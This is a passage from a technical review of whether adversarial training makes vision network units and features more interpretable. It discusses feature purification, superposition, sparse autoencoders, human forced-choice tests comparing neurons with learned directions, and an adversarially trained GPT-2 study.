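An earlier theory, from Allen-Zhu and Li's *Feature Purification* (2020), is about the neurons themselves. They studied a two-layer network whose inputs are sparse sums of hidden features plus noise. They argue that standard training mixes small amounts of many features into each neuron's weights, and that adversarial training removes these mixtures. For this setting, they prove that standard training produces a network that small perturbations can fool and adversarial training produces a robust one. They also illustrate the idea with classifiers trained on tiny photographs.

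Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 on stripes and 0.01 on each of 10,000 other features. If an ordinary image contains 20 of the others at full strength, they add at most 0.2 to the response. But together the small weights have a length of

$$\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.01^2} = 1,$$

as large as the weight on stripes. An attacker who makes a tiny change to all 10,000 features can raise the response as much as one who makes an equally large change to the stripes.

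This neuron's top photographs would be full of stripes both before and after adversarial training, but its synthesised image would become much clearer, as in the earlier example of a unit with a visible and an invisible part. The theory is therefore a version of the search explanation, and it fits the human results quite well.

When units respond strongly to several unrelated things, superposition instead predicts that removing some of those things will make the photographs more uniform too.

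### Trained image classifiers

Nobody knows the true list of features in a trained image classifier, so researchers can't count features per dimension as they can in a toy network. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders for an indirect estimate. They reasoned that an SAE with a fixed number of active features should reconstruct a layer less accurately if many features overlap there. They trained SAEs on ResNet-18s that Salman and colleagues had released, with L2 limits of 0, 1, 3 and 5, and allowed 8, 16 or 32 active features. At each setting, the SAEs reconstructed the more robust networks more accurately. (The layer widths in the paper are those of a ResNet-50, so it may have misstated either the widths or the network.)

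Reduced superposition is not the only possible explanation for this, though Gorton and Lewis could think of no other. If a layer's activity varies mainly along a few directions, an SAE can reconstruct it easily whether or not the features overlap. Robust networks might have such activity because they detect simpler things. Something similar seems to happen in language models. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, continued training GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with and without attacks on its word representations. Stronger adversarial training concentrated the variation in fewer directions, and the SAE's reconstruction error was 2.65% lower for the robust model than for the standard one.

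Features also may not be easier to understand when an SAE reconstructs a layer well. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested this for SAEs on several vision models. They gave a language model captions of image patches, along with how strongly an SAE feature responded to each, and asked it to name the concept. A language model then used that concept to predict the feature's response to patches of other images. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual responses, which they validated in a user study. It didn't correlate with reconstruction accuracy or the other standard measures of SAE quality. Better reconstruction of robust networks is therefore weak evidence that people would understand their features more easily.

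Gorton and Lewis also found that adversarial images activate more SAE features than ordinary ones. In the last stage of the network, a PGD attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351. We would expect this if attacks exploit interference, but an SAE might also use more features for any unfamiliar activity.

Stevinson and colleagues tested the interference theory in trained vision transformers, most of which had a narrow layer just before the class scores. When ten classes shared two dimensions, the overlap between the classes' directions predicted how an attack would change the scores of classes it wasn't aimed at, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. So attacks on trained classifiers do exploit interference when there is a lot of it.

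However, reducing the interference made little difference to robustness. With ten dimensions instead of two, the average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. The attacks presumably found other weaknesses, perhaps including superposition in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues accept that superposition may be a secondary cause of adversarial vulnerability in networks with capacity to spare. They did not study adversarial training, so they can't say whether it reduces interference in such networks.

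### Fewer unrelated things per unit

If adversarial training reduces superposition in vision networks, and features align at least partly with neurons, robust units should respond to fewer unrelated things. Gorton and Lewis treat it as established that robust networks have markedly more interpretable neurons, citing Engstrom and colleagues, and list this among the phenomena that superposition can explain. But the human test with photographs showed no clear gain in interpretability, and the number of concepts per unit fell only modestly in Chen and colleagues' networks.

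The gain may be so small partly because the forced-choice test barely penalises some mixed units. Suppose a unit's reference images are five zebras and four bicycles, and the query images are a cartwheel and a sand dune. Anyone would pick the cartwheel. A unit with two obvious themes can therefore score as highly as a unit with one, and the score should fall only when there are too many themes for nine images to cover or when people can't recognise them. Adversarial training could reduce a unit from three themes to two without changing its score.

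The other possibility is that the robust network has fewer features, but each is still spread across many neurons. Testing this requires a way to find the features' directions.

### People's scores on neurons and learned directions

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* compared neurons with directions learned from a layer's activity. A set of these directions is called a dictionary. For each of 80 neurons in a standard ResNet-50, Colin and colleagues took the 300 images that activated it most and recorded the whole layer's activity on them. They then found ten directions using non-negative matrix factorisation rather than an SAE. This method approximates the activity as a sum of a few patterns with no negative values. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten across the 300 images.

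Participants took the forced-choice test on either the neurons or the directions. The researchers recruited 481 people, of whom 392 passed the checks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the "subject control" version, described earlier, both sets of reference images come from the same or related categories.

| Network and test | Neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no subject control | 78.8 | 83.5 |
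| ResNet-50, subject control | 76.2 | 85.1 |
| VGG16, subject control | 77.1 | 81.5 |

People did significantly better with the learned directions each time. With the subject control, scores on the directions rose with depth in both networks, while scores on the neurons showed no significant trend. The directions also affected the networks' decisions at least as much as the neurons did, so people weren't just doing better on patterns the networks don't use.

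The forced-choice test can therefore detect some of the benefit of separating mixed features. But part of the difference may come from how the researchers chose the directions. They kept the most common of ten directions, which favours a clear, dominant theme, and they did not select the neurons this way.

The comparison between VGG16 and ResNet-50 is the best support for the third position. People scored about the same for both networks on neurons, but 3.6 points higher for ResNet-50 on learned directions (one-sided $p = 0.016$). Testing only neurons had hidden this difference. The machine interpretability score had been higher for VGG16, at 89.27% against 87.40%.

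Colin and colleagues explain this by measuring how closely each learned direction matches a single neuron, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. ResNet-50 averaged 0.40 and VGG16 averaged 0.45, so ResNet-50's directions are spread over more neurons. In the preprint, they treat this as a sign of greater superposition, but in the journal abstract they call the representations only "potentially more superposed".

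### Other directions, and the case for neurons

Other studies also favour learned directions over neurons, but they disagree about how to find them, and SAEs aren't always the best method. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn et al., 2023) scored directions with a forerunner of the machine interpretability score. It takes the five images that most activate a direction and automatically rates how similar they look. In an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on tiny photographs, directions found by k-means, a simple method of grouping similar data, scored higher than both neurons and SAE directions. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey et al., 2025) found that principal components, the directions along which activity varies most, were significantly more interpretable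 than neurons in AlexNet.

The Klindt result covers only one layer and relies on a rough proxy for human judgement. The proxy agreed fairly well with people's judgements on a ResNet-50's early layers but less well on later ones, where superposition may matter more.

Single neurons still match human concepts better than arbitrary directions do. *Network Dissection* (2017) applied random rotations to the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, and the match got worse as the rotation got larger. Training must therefore have aligned the channels with recognisable concepts to some degree.

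### Learned directions in robust networks

Colin and colleagues argue that testing single neurons underrates the network with more superposition. If adversarial training reduces superposition, that network is the standard ResNet-50, and testing learned directions instead should improve its results more than the robust network's. People might then even do better on the standard network than on the robust one.

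The neuron tests would have underrated the robust network only if its features were cleaner but spread over more neurons. This is possible, because the number of features and their alignment with neurons can change separately, as in the toy network. But Colin and colleagues measured alignment only in ResNet-50 and VGG16, both trained in the standard way.

No published human test appears to compare SAE features in a robust and a standard version of the same vision network. The closest is Colin and colleagues' study of SAE features in six vision transformers, which lists no adversarially trained model.

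The best-matched comparison of SAE features is in a language model and involved no human participants. In the GPT-2 study, Elimadi used a task in which the model has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. The robust and standard models both did this almost perfectly. At the relevant words, 1,196 SAE features were active in the robust model and 1,612 in the standard one. Someone studying the robust model would therefore have fewer features to inspect, though each could be just as hard to understand.

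Elimadi also counted the connections between model components needed to reproduce the behaviour. To recover 95% of it, the robust model needed 2,000 connections and the standard model 16,000. At 85% they needed the same number, and at 70% the standard model needed about half as many as the robust one. So the robust model was simpler only when the explanation had to be nearly complete. Wong and colleagues' results for ImageNet classifiers suggest the opposite, since restricting each class to ten units reduced the robust network's accuracy far more than the standard one's. But they counted neurons in the penultimate layer, and a robust vision network might need fewer parts if researchers counted learned features instead.
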